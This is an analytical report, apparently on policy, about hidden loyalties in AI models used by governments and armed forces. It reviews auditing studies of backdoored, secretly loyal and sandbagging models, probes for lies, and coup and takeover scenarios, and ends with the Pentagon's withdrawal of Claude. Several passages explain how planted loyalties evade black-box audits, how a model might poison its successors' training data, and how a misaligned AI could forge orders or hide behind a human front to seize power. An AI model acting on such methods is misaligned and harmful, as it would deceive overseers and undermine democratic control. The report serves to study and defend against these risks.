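A good guess about where to look helps testers far more than running more tests. If they can narrow the search to a subject on which the loyalty shows in 1 answer out of 100, then 300 tests give the same 95 percent chance of seeing it. In this example, the guess cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of 1,000, and several research groups have now measured how much such information helps in practice.

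### Auditing games

In an auditing game, some researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and others try to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude to exploit fictional errors in reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

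Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual formats, and used software that breaks the model's internal activity into features a person can label. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

That is how an ordinary customer uses a model, so the result is discouraging for buyers. But it is one failure by one team, and the other three teams had unusually good evidence to find because the training data included documents describing the fictional errors.

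Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the auditing game repeatable by giving the auditor's job to an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned a model, submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Even under this generous rule, it succeeded in only 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many fragments of raw text, raised this to 58 percent. On the group of models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22 percent across all the tools.

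Tools that read the models' internals mostly did worse here than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with the result of the earlier game. This may be partly because the best prompting tools also need privileged access. A normal chat product does not let the customer make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. Internal readings did help with some behaviors. One group of models expressed skepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation, a slant that would suit a compromised developer. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this slant in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words.

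The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A current frontier model would probably do better, though the models it audited would be more capable too.

### A loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* comes closest to a government's problem, because the hidden aim is loyalty to a person. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to encourage political violence or sabotage when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help a particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5 percent of similar ones that did not. Otherwise, the models behaved almost exactly as they had before this training.

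The auditors had no access to the weights, and the researchers gave them different amounts of information. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, or a secret loyalty, found nothing with any of five standard techniques. Telling them the activation condition did not help. When they knew the politician's name instead, the best technique produced evidence of the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts, and most techniques still produced none.

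Each of those zeros came from only 30 outputs. A technique that worked 9 percent of the time would fail in all 30 attempts about one time in 17, so the experiment cannot distinguish a weak technique from a useless one. The largest model was also small by 2026 standards, and it showed its loyalty less reliably in conversations unlike those it was trained on, which left the auditors less to find.

Even so, the pattern suggests that a buyer should begin with who would benefit. The ICML position paper makes a similar point, that a secret loyalty gives defenders a place to start because, unlike ordinary misalignment, it favors a specific actor. Testers could list plausible beneficiaries and conditions and try every pair. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call such a brute-force search computationally prohibitive, which is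 probably true for a small research team but not for the Pentagon. The search would still miss the loyalty if the right condition were not on the list. And when the researchers named both the politician and the condition, some models with no planted loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers, so the search would turn up false leads.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was planted, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

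The share of planted documents could be far smaller in a frontier model's training data. *AI Integrity*, a report for US policymakers (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), cites Anthropic research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a fixed cue that sets off a fixed behavior. If 250 planted documents sat among 10 billion, a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 400,000 tries. A true loyalty might take more documents, since the model has to judge when and how to help someone. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a fixed backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 examples and the loyalty needed about 60,000. A loyalty flexible enough to be really dangerous may therefore leave more evidence in the data, though this helps only if someone outside the plot can look at it.

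### When the testers accuse the wrong models

Most of these experiments measure how often auditors find a fault that exists. A government also has to avoid excluding a sound supplier, as the Anthropic dispute showed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their testers received five models, two of which sandbagged, or concealed how capable they were, in some evaluations. After 160 person-hours, the testers had correctly identified one sandbagger, but they had cleared the other and wrongly flagged the three that did not sandbag.

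The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would average two and a half. In the first round, readings of the models' internals had flagged one of the sandbaggers, but also models that were not sandbagging, and the testers could not tell which readings to trust.

This is direct evidence about what a government can do, because the UK AI Security Institute ran the game with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. It is somewhat pessimistic, since the opposing team knew the testers' methods and was trying to fool them. The game also tested for hidden abilities, which differ from loyalty to a person. More encouragingly, retraining a model that was hiding its ability on a single correct answer restored its full performance, so removing the fault was easier than proving it existed.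 This may not work for loyalties, because the retrainers would need an example of good behavior from the situation that triggers the loyalty.

### Reading the model's internals

A model produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize a pattern in these numbers, such as the pattern that accompanies a false statement. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, published by the research group Forethought in May 2026, still listed as an open question whether methods of this kind could detect a secret loyalty.

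Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in October, in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, each labeled for whether the model said something it had reason to know was false, and then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and one of them was lying. Nobody could have told which by reading the transcripts. Given one lie and one honest denial picked at random, the probe scored the lie higher 99.5 percent of the time, while guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

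This measure ranged from 90.4 to 99.7 percent for five of the eight models, and was 81 and 83 percent for two others and 63 percent for the last. Seven of the eight came from a June 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, which had found probes ineffective on them. About four months later, probes had substantial success on the same models, so any conclusion about what probes can do may soon be out of date.

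A much simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 91.3 percent against 90.8 for the main probe. After a denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and recorded the probability it gave each possible reply. A buyer could do this with only the model's output probabilities, which a developer can supply over an ordinary connection without sharing the weights.

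Both methods detect false denials, so the tester has to ask about the right goal. The interrogators in the experiment named a specific goal each time. A tester who hasn't thought of the port or politician involved won't ask about it, and so will have no false denial to measure.

The probe had a more serious limit with the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, while treating users of the free version normally. When the user appeared to be a business customer, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest ones. It caught only 2 percent of the same denials, no better than chance, when the user appeared to be on the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while the goal is dormant. They think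 probes are ready for monitoring models in use but not yet for clearing them beforehand.

Even the more accurate probes can raise mostly false alarms when hidden goals are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal and that testers judge each model on one answer. If a probe catches 94 percent of the models with the goal and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, about 32 percent of its alarms will be correct. An alarm would justify a closer look at the model, but not a public accusation against the company.

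A model can also behave differently in a test than in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models often suspect they are being tested. Earlier that year, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argued that if models can recognize tests, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposed that auditors use probes to check whether a model internally distinguishes tests from real work. A model might make that distinction and still behave the same way in both, so finding it would be a reason for caution and further testing.

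### What government testers can examine

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that external tests alone "seem insufficient for national security needs", and recommend combining readings of a model's internals with an audit of its training data. The Pentagon's known tests of Claude Gov relied on prompts and answers, so they fall well short of that standard. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether a model does its job, and would probably catch a fault as crude as Grok's.

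The Pentagon was better placed to test Claude Gov than most purchases, since the weights sat on other companies' computers, beyond Anthropic's control. In principle, those companies could have run probes on the model while analysts used it, to examine it in the situations that matter. Nothing public indicates that anyone did. When a developer runs the model in its own cloud, only the developer can run such probes unless the contract provides otherwise, so a compromised developer would be reporting on itself.

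A buyer who holds a copy of the model can at least check that nobody has replaced or altered it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved one. This can detect tampering after delivery, but if the loyalty was there from the start, the hashes will still match.

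Washington's wider testing program has a different purpose. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for federal review and the White House was pressing Meta to join. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests that measure how well models can hack, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted in September that the framework was still not public. A hidden loyalty affects what a model does without being asked, so a test of how well it hacks on request could miss the loyalty even if the model takes the test honestly and gets an accurate score.

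The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models for political slant at least once. In 2025, it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the center could run its own copies, and it knew which government's narratives to test for. Banerjee and Aarne rank such broad bias as the least worrying form of tampering, because ordinary evaluations can find it.

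Britain's institute has published more work on hidden aims than any other government body. It has built models with planted goals, run auditing games against its own staff, and tested frontier models before release. It depends on developers' consent, however, and no government appears to have published an audit of the training data behind a proprietary frontier model. Developers treat that data as a trade secret, and it may be the best evidence of a hidden loyalty.

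Hegseth's 30-day target also leaves little time for audits on the scale of the sandbagging game, which took 240 person-hours and still ended with three wrong verdicts.

But the Pentagon has leverage that a testing institute lacks, because it can decline to buy. It could use its contracts to demand output probabilities, the right to run probes, and supervised access to training records, just as it used them to demand the any-lawful-use clause. It could also weigh that access when choosing a supplier, as it already does with speed of delivery.

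## The scenario of secretly loyal AI in government and armed forces

If a hidden loyalty went undetected by the developer and the government's testers, its effects would depend on the work the state had given to AI. The most detailed account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. They focus mostly on human plotters, such as company executives, heads of state and generals, but much of their argument also applies to an AI with goals of its own.

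### The argument for AI-enabled coups

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who already holds office strips away the checks on it, usually over years, as happened in Venezuela. The case that AI makes both easier has five premises:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power, and can run robots that replace soldiers.
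2. Governments and armed forces give AI the jobs that people do now.
3. One person or a small group controls what this AI does, or has far better AI than anyone else.
4. That gives them enough force, or enough political advantage, to take power before others can stop them.
5. Afterwards they can rule without much cooperation from the population, because AI can do the work of anyone who strikes or resigns.

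The Forethought researchers wrote in April 2025 that the scenario required AI far more capable than any then available, though they thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

They describe three risk factors that could make the third premise true. One is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Suppose a president, as commander in chief, insists that military robots follow presidential orders, and the supplier trains them to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. In an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast (episode 46), Davidson said that this might be completely legal under current law. The president would also have no plot to conceal, since every step would be public and have an official reason.

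Another route is a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until one of them designed weapons for the army. The army might inspect those weapons carefully, but the loyalty would have entered the company's systems years earlier. Davidson thinks this is technically much harder than the president's route, because a test invented five years later could still expose the scheme if someone has kept a copy of the weights.

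The last is exclusive access. A few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan strategy, win elections, or hack the army's machines. They could do this even if the government had not adopted their AI.

The Forethought researchers combine all three in a story set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development into a single project under Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has this AI plant loyalty to him in every later system, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. In this story, the government couldn't turn the supplier away because it had set up the supplier itself.

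### People who can refuse an order

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives some of the credit to commanders whose refusal to follow orders "probably prevented a greater catastrophe".

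Officers and officials can have this effect without rebelling openly, by asking for an order in writing or carrying it out slowly. Suppose an illegal order must pass through ten people, each with a 10 percent chance of blocking it. If they decide independently, the order has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of getting through, or about 35 percent. If obedient AI replaces eight of the ten, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent. Real people do not decide independently, which probably makes the loss of human checks worse, since an officer who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse too.

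AI is already replacing some of the people who do intelligence work. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that individual government employees or contractors were using AI to automate work that once required teams of analysts. The surveillance cases Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most powerful ones. Klein thought AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

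Surveillance that needs fewer staff is a problem in itself if a head of state wants to misuse it. Governments often hold legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A leader with enough AI could search every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages for an offense without needing a new law. Fewer analysts would also know about the program and be able to leak it.

Armies adopt new technology slowly, which is a good reason to doubt the scenario where it depends on robot soldiers. In 2026 the Pentagon used frontier models mainly for office work and analysis, and people still approved the strikes. The Forethought researchers reply that a threatening rival could push an army to adopt AI faster, and that the plot does not require the army to automate everything. Slow adoption is already less reassuring for staff work. In exercises, Maven let a small fraction of the usual targeting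 staff do the job, which left fewer people who could question an order.

### Why a few battalions can be enough

According to the Forethought researchers, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson's explanation on AXRP comes from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, and they want to be with the winner if fighting starts. The plotters therefore need to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the coup, which is why they seize radio stations. Some have called the senior officers together, announced that everyone in the room had agreed, and waited for objections.

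A small calculation shows how this can paralyze a loyal army. Say that a commander who resists gains 1 if the rest of the army resists too, and loses 4 if it does not. Resisting is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the others will join satisfies

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, which means *p* > 0.8.

If every commander in the country thought wider resistance was only 70 percent likely, they would all stay in barracks, even if they all hated the coup.

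Automated forces would change this calculation, though not always in the plotters' favor. Davidson thinks 10 percent of military AI being secretly loyal would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The seemingly prudent step of telling military AI to stay out of politics would therefore help the plotters. But if everyone knew the machines would resist an illegal seizure of power, *p* would rise for the human commanders, and this might deter the attempt altogether.

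Rival services could also resist. A navy or a national police force has its own commanders and often its own equipment, so plotters who controlled the army would not automatically control it. But these services also have to guess what everyone else will do. In one of the Forethought scenarios, which involves no robots, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everybody at once that the coup has broad support. This might well fail, since officers can telephone people they trust. After the assembly's vote in Seoul, every commander had the same public evidence that martial law had lost its legal basis. An AI adviser would have to counter evidence like that within hours.

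Davidson himself thought it might be too hard for a loyalty planted in one general model, such as a future GPT, to spread to all the systems that control an army's weapons. He said an army would probably have hundreds of specialized systems running different equipment, rather than one general model flying every drone, and contractors would use human engineers or other AI to review the designs.

The difficulty shrinks if one developer's AI is so far ahead that it designs most of the weapons, particularly if it hurriedly reuses the same software across them. A few shared flaws could then make many systems vulnerable at once. The military can avoid this by spreading the design work among several developers, though this is slower and more expensive.

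### When the hidden master is the AI itself

The Forethought researchers say their argument does not depend on whether developers succeed in aligning AI. If developers succeed, a leader can align it to himself. If they fail without realizing it, a leader might stage a coup with AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and hold power until the AI took it from him.

A misaligned AI could also try without a human plotter, but it would start from a different position:

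| What the plot needs | A person controls the AI | The AI pursues its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the armed forces | A leader can order its adoption | Officials must choose it, perhaps on its own advice |
| Obedience to the plotter | Open or hidden | Hidden |
| Passing the tests | Plotters can train it on the tests in advance | It must work out for itself how to pass |
| Acceptance by other units | They can expect to serve a new government | It probably needs a human front or forged orders |
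| Secrecy | Accomplices and training records may give it away | It has no human accomplices at the start |

An AI seizing power for itself would have a harder time than a human leader, mainly because it would lose the option of having robots openly obey it. A legislature might let robots answer to a president, but it is hard to imagine one knowingly letting them answer to an AI. Singh's argument is also weaker in this case. Officers accept a coup partly because they expect to have a career under the new ruler, and few would expect much from an AI that had turned on its makers. The AI would do better to stay hidden and issue orders in the name of a general or the president.

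The risk of replacing people with AI applies fully in this scenario. A robot that cannot refuse an illegal order from a president also cannot refuse an order forged in the president's name, and an office reduced to two analysts has fewer people who might spot the forgery.

Davidson expects AI with hidden loyalties to people to become possible before misaligned AI could hide its goals equally well. A company could use a million copies of a very capable AI to design a loyalty and teach a model to pass every known test. A model that acquired its goals by accident would have to work out its situation alone, without having practiced for the tests.

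Filan suggested on AXRP that the ability to make AI conceal a loyalty should frighten the executives plotting to use it, because it shows that AI could also conceal a loyalty from them. Davidson was not persuaded. He said the company might have better tests than anyone outside, and that planting a loyalty in a model it was already willing to sell might not make the model much more likely to have goals of its own. Filan then pointed out that a plotter must also push the AI into the armed forces faster than he otherwise would. Davidson granted that this "provides some hope", since executives who worry about misalignment would hesitate, though it would not stop those who don't.

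When asked for a probability, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover at roughly the same. He called the number "very made up". His rough calculation gave two doubtful steps a 40 percent chance each, or 16 percent overall, and he then wondered whether to go higher because both a company and a president could try. These estimates are weak evidence of the true odds, but Davidson, who specializes in human coups, takes the risk of AI seizing power for itself about as seriously.

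### Whether a loyalty survives retraining

Developers replace their models several times a year, so in a plot that takes years, the AI's secret loyalty or goals must survive many rounds of training. A president who gives orders publicly doesn't face this problem. An executive can plant the loyalty again in each new model, but a misaligned AI has to pass its goals on to later models without help.

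In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic examined how Claude Opus 4.6 might do this while writing or editing training data for later models. The model would have to insert enough poisoned data to change its successor's goals, while making each example too subtle to serve as proof and keeping the suspicious total small. Anthropic doubted that examples too subtle for anyone to notice could compete with ordinary training on clean data. It gave most weight to having seen essentially no sign that the model had such a motive, and less to its filters and spot checks, because the automatic filters cover much, but not all, of the training data.

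This reply is fairly convincing for the models of early 2026. It will be less so as AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, because a model that also writes the training code and helps run the tests has more ways to pass on a secret loyalty. The Forethought researchers want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it, so that one corrupted system cannot both plant a loyalty and approve the result.

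### Influence over decisions

The plot described so far relies on force, but an AI could also gain power through advice, drafting and analysis, without any robots. This route is much closer to how governments used frontier models in 2026.

Anthropic has analyzed this scenario under the name "decision sabotage within major governments". The February report describes the danger as a model that can "significantly shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers" and uses this ability to influence government actions for its own ends. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside of use at AI developers.

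It first estimated what the model would have to do. Steering a government would take frequent action, across many conversations with decision-makers and their advisers, and moderately complex planning about what to show to whom. It then rated three things that stand in the way:

- As a strong mitigating factor, Anthropic saw no consistent goals that would lead Claude to try. Because the sabotage would require frequent action in many settings, it found this "largely sufficient to rule out risk".
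- As a moderate factor, it expected governments to use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic does, since they tend to be conservative about new technology.
- As a weak factor, it thought operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, although Anthropic itself can see little of what its customers do.

The report gives no separate overall rating for government decisions. Anthropic raised its broad rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

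The strong factor is convincing for a slow campaign to bend a government's policy, which would need a model to pursue the same goal in thousands of conversations. It is weaker for a single decision, such as whether to renew a contract or allow one company's AI into a weapons program, because a planted loyalty might need to act only once. Anthropic partly conceded this, writing that its limited view of government use made realistic testing difficult, so it could not be confident of catching a backdoor an adversary had planted for that setting. It had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely to work.

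Events have weakened the moderate factor. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models is not conservative. One of the assumptions Anthropic listed in the same report was that no major government relied on Claude in a way that would let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic said that credible evidence of any language model being used that way, in a major government that also used Claude, would cast doubt on its analysis. The March press reports about Claude's role in Maven may not be such evidence, but they come close enough that the assumption needed to be re-examined.

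Anthropic's reports have covered the subject inconsistently. The 2025 pilot risk report included decision sabotage in governments as one of its pathways to catastrophe. The April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview named six pathways, none of them about governments. The August report included governments again.

The February report also describes a brief test of Claude Gov, then a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light extra training to make it refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic found little or no change in its measures of deception and sabotage, but Claude Gov was significantly more willing to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic reasonably treated this as misuse with little bearing on sabotage, but the Forethought researchers fear misuse by a leader most. Training a model to refuse intelligence analysts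 less often may also make it more obedient to a president who is breaking the law.

Governments could measure how vulnerable their officials are to a model that secretly misleads them. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, a paper on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes an experiment in which people make fictional business decisions using more material than they could absorb without a model's help. The model tries to steer them to the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. An agency could run the same experiment with old policy files and its own officials to find out how often they notice.

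Influence over decisions can also become control of armed force. Officials who ask an AI to compare command systems for drones might get a well-argued paper recommending fewer human approvals because that would be faster. The recommendation might even be right. If ministries followed such advice for several years, they could hand over the army's chain of command one procurement at a time, without any step that looked like a coup.

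### When a state stops needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of the state without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that states, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because these systems could not function without human participation. A government needs citizens to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight, so it has reasons to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, those reasons weaken. Voting would continue, but governments would risk less by ignoring voters.

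In this account, each ministry that replaces clerks with AI saves money, and each company that does the same beats a competitor that does not. These changes reinforce one another, since firms that depend little on human workers can use their wealth to win rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and catastrophic for humanity, even if no AI is misaligned in the usual sense and no developer is compromised.

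Tests for hidden loyalties would not detect a problem here, because no loyalty would be hidden. But both accounts work through the loss of people whose cooperation the state needs. The Forethought researchers make a similar comparison to countries with large oil revenues, whose governments often become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers.

Norway fits this comparison poorly because it has a great deal of oil and remains thoroughly democratic. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need for them. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, civil servants and police officers, and a heavily automated state would not. Gradual disempowerment matters as a route from a compromised developer into state power mainly because it would leave fewer people able to resist once the compromise was discovered.

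### AI that follows the law

A perfectly aligned AI could still help a leader stage a coup, so some researchers want government AI to put the law above its instructions. This "law-following AI" would refuse an illegal order from a general or a president, as a conscientious officer might. Forethought's policy proposals support the idea and list open questions, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. A narrower version would only forbid AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

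In a constitutional crisis, the parties disagree about what the law is, and the AI would need some way to choose between their interpretations. The Forethought researchers considered three ways. It could work out what the people who wrote its rules had intended, but this would give those people great power, especially if nobody else could tell what they had intended. It could predict how a court would rule, but then it would also obey a court that was itself seizing power. Or it could interpret the text for itself, but then it might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Davidson prefers to have it predict what the judges would say if they were reasonable and acting in good faith. The researchers' firmest advice is to test the AI on an enormous number of strange cases before deployment.

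Filan worried that such an AI could work too well, because American independence was illegal and an army that always enforced the law would have prevented it. Davidson agreed that his approach might lock in too much. He added that no setting is neutral, because once the United States has automated its army, it has decided what that army will do if California tries to secede, whether or not anyone discussed it.

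The proposal also conflicts with how the Pentagon buys AI. An any-lawful-use clause does not require a model to obey unlawful orders, but the Pentagon expects to judge for itself what is lawful. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply chain law, a developer whose model wrongly refused a lawful order could be excluded as a risk. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train military models to obey.

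Law-following AI would be an obstacle to a president who relied on its open obedience. It would do little against a hidden loyalty, because whoever planted the loyalty could also train the AI to follow the law except in the one situation where the loyalty was meant to take effect.

### Logs that a legislature can read

Developers are poorly placed to police their government customers, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep data. Forethought proposes instead that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. Forethought also proposes letting whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress, and giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive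 branch for Congress, more capacity to examine military AI.

Logs would help against both a lawless leader and a dishonest model. If a president told an AI to search opponents' tax records, the logs would contain the order, whereas a spoken request to a loyal aide would leave no written record. Investigators could also search the logs for a repeated slant in the model's output, like the one around the port in the targeting example.

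Reading the logs is the hard part. At the five million requests a day assumed earlier for the Pentagon's heaviest users, it would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day, at one minute per request. AI would have to do most of the reading, and that AI could not come from the developer under suspicion. Forethought is optimistic because AI "thinks out loud" and can leave more complete records than a human official. But a secretly loyal model may not write down its real reasons, in which case the log would show what it recommended but not why.

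Secrecy limits this remedy further. The most consequential uses are classified, and a committee can inspect only the programs it knows about.

### Several people to authorize force

The last remedy is to put people back into the chain of command. The Forethought researchers describe two designs. In the first, junior officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general could move a large force only by persuading many subordinates. In the second, a large force would act as one unit but accept orders only when several senior officers approve. Larger changes of objective would require more approvals, and a court could perhaps have a veto. The researchers also suggest, more tentatively, forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens at home.

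These rules would recreate the protection that South Korea had in 2024, and they would work best against a human plotter. They could fail against a compromised AI if the weapon's own AI decides whether enough officers have approved, because a disloyal system can ignore the answer. The researchers therefore recommend an off-switch with simple fixed programming that does not depend on a neural network behaving well. Someone other than the AI's developer would also need to supply it. Even a sound mechanism protects little if five officers approve a strike after reading the same misleading summary.

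Waiting for approvals takes time that an army under attack may not have. Forethought accepts that some safeguards could slow adoption, and says that a democracy must also survive its foreign competitors. Requiring several approvals only for domestic deployments and large changes of objective, which a coup almost always involves, would avoid most of the delay and keep missile defense fast.

A determined leader could abolish any of these rules, but the Forethought researchers still expect them to help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity, and because removing a well-known safeguard would alert everyone else. Removing one might draw less attention in the United States, where the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Forethought suggests putting such rules into the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress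 has to pass anyway.

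## How the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems

In the fifth step of the argument, the state fails to withdraw the AI in time. In 2026 the US government withdrew Claude, a frontier model it already relied on, which gives a rough measure of how long withdrawal takes. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27. By September 10, 195 days later, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models. Officials knew from the start which model they wanted to remove, and Anthropic had offered to help.

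### Civilian agencies left quickly, and some could return

On March 2, the first working day after the order, three civilian departments (State, Treasury and Health) told their staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The government's personnel office, which had only been trying Claude in a test environment, had already stopped. At the Treasury, roughly 100 engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products. A spokesman said they had switched easily to tools from OpenAI and Google, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

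The State Department had more to lose, because thousands of its staff use an internal chatbot called StateChat for summaries, drafts and translations. But StateChat's designers had built it to work with several models, so the department could quickly replace Claude and keep the chatbot running. It switched to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* described as outdated.

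Turning off a chat window is also much easier than finding every program that uses Claude. The Health Department disabled staff access at once, but told its divisions to start by "understanding dependencies" and not to change other systems yet. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half of them. The number of agencies using Claude was almost certainly higher, since the Treasury's inventory did not mention it even though 100 of its engineers used it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to investigate possible cyberattacks through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud.

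The civilian ban lasted five weeks. Judge Lin suspended the president's order on March 26, and on April 3 the General Services Administration (GSA) put Anthropic back on its list of approved suppliers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. GSA (2026) also said it would offer Anthropic's models in its own chatbot again and let agencies connect their systems to Anthropic's products. The injunction allowed agencies to return to Claude but did not require them to, and an agency that had already retrained its staff on another product had less reason to switch back.

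### The Pentagon's deadlines

The Pentagon planned a slower removal. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 6 memo in which Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using the products on defense work.

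The date then slipped, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found by comparing several internal documents.

| Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | August 27 |
| Davies's first memorandum, March 6 | September 2 |
| Davies's second memorandum, April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors, July 9 | September 1 |

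Davies's two memorandums were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin's injunction took effect on the date of the second memorandum, so the Pentagon was probably now presenting the removal as an ordinary choice of supplier. The new memorandum restarted the 180-day period, which added almost four weeks. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

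The technical work also started late. On March 17, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early June. But on September 10, Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". He expected to finish the rest by the end of the month.

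Removing the last tenth seems to have been slow. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026), a Russian news report of August 26, already gave the figure of 90 percent about two weeks before Michael did. The two figures may count different things, since the Russian report referred to products and Michael to classified work. Still, the Pentagon could plausibly have left the hardest systems until last.

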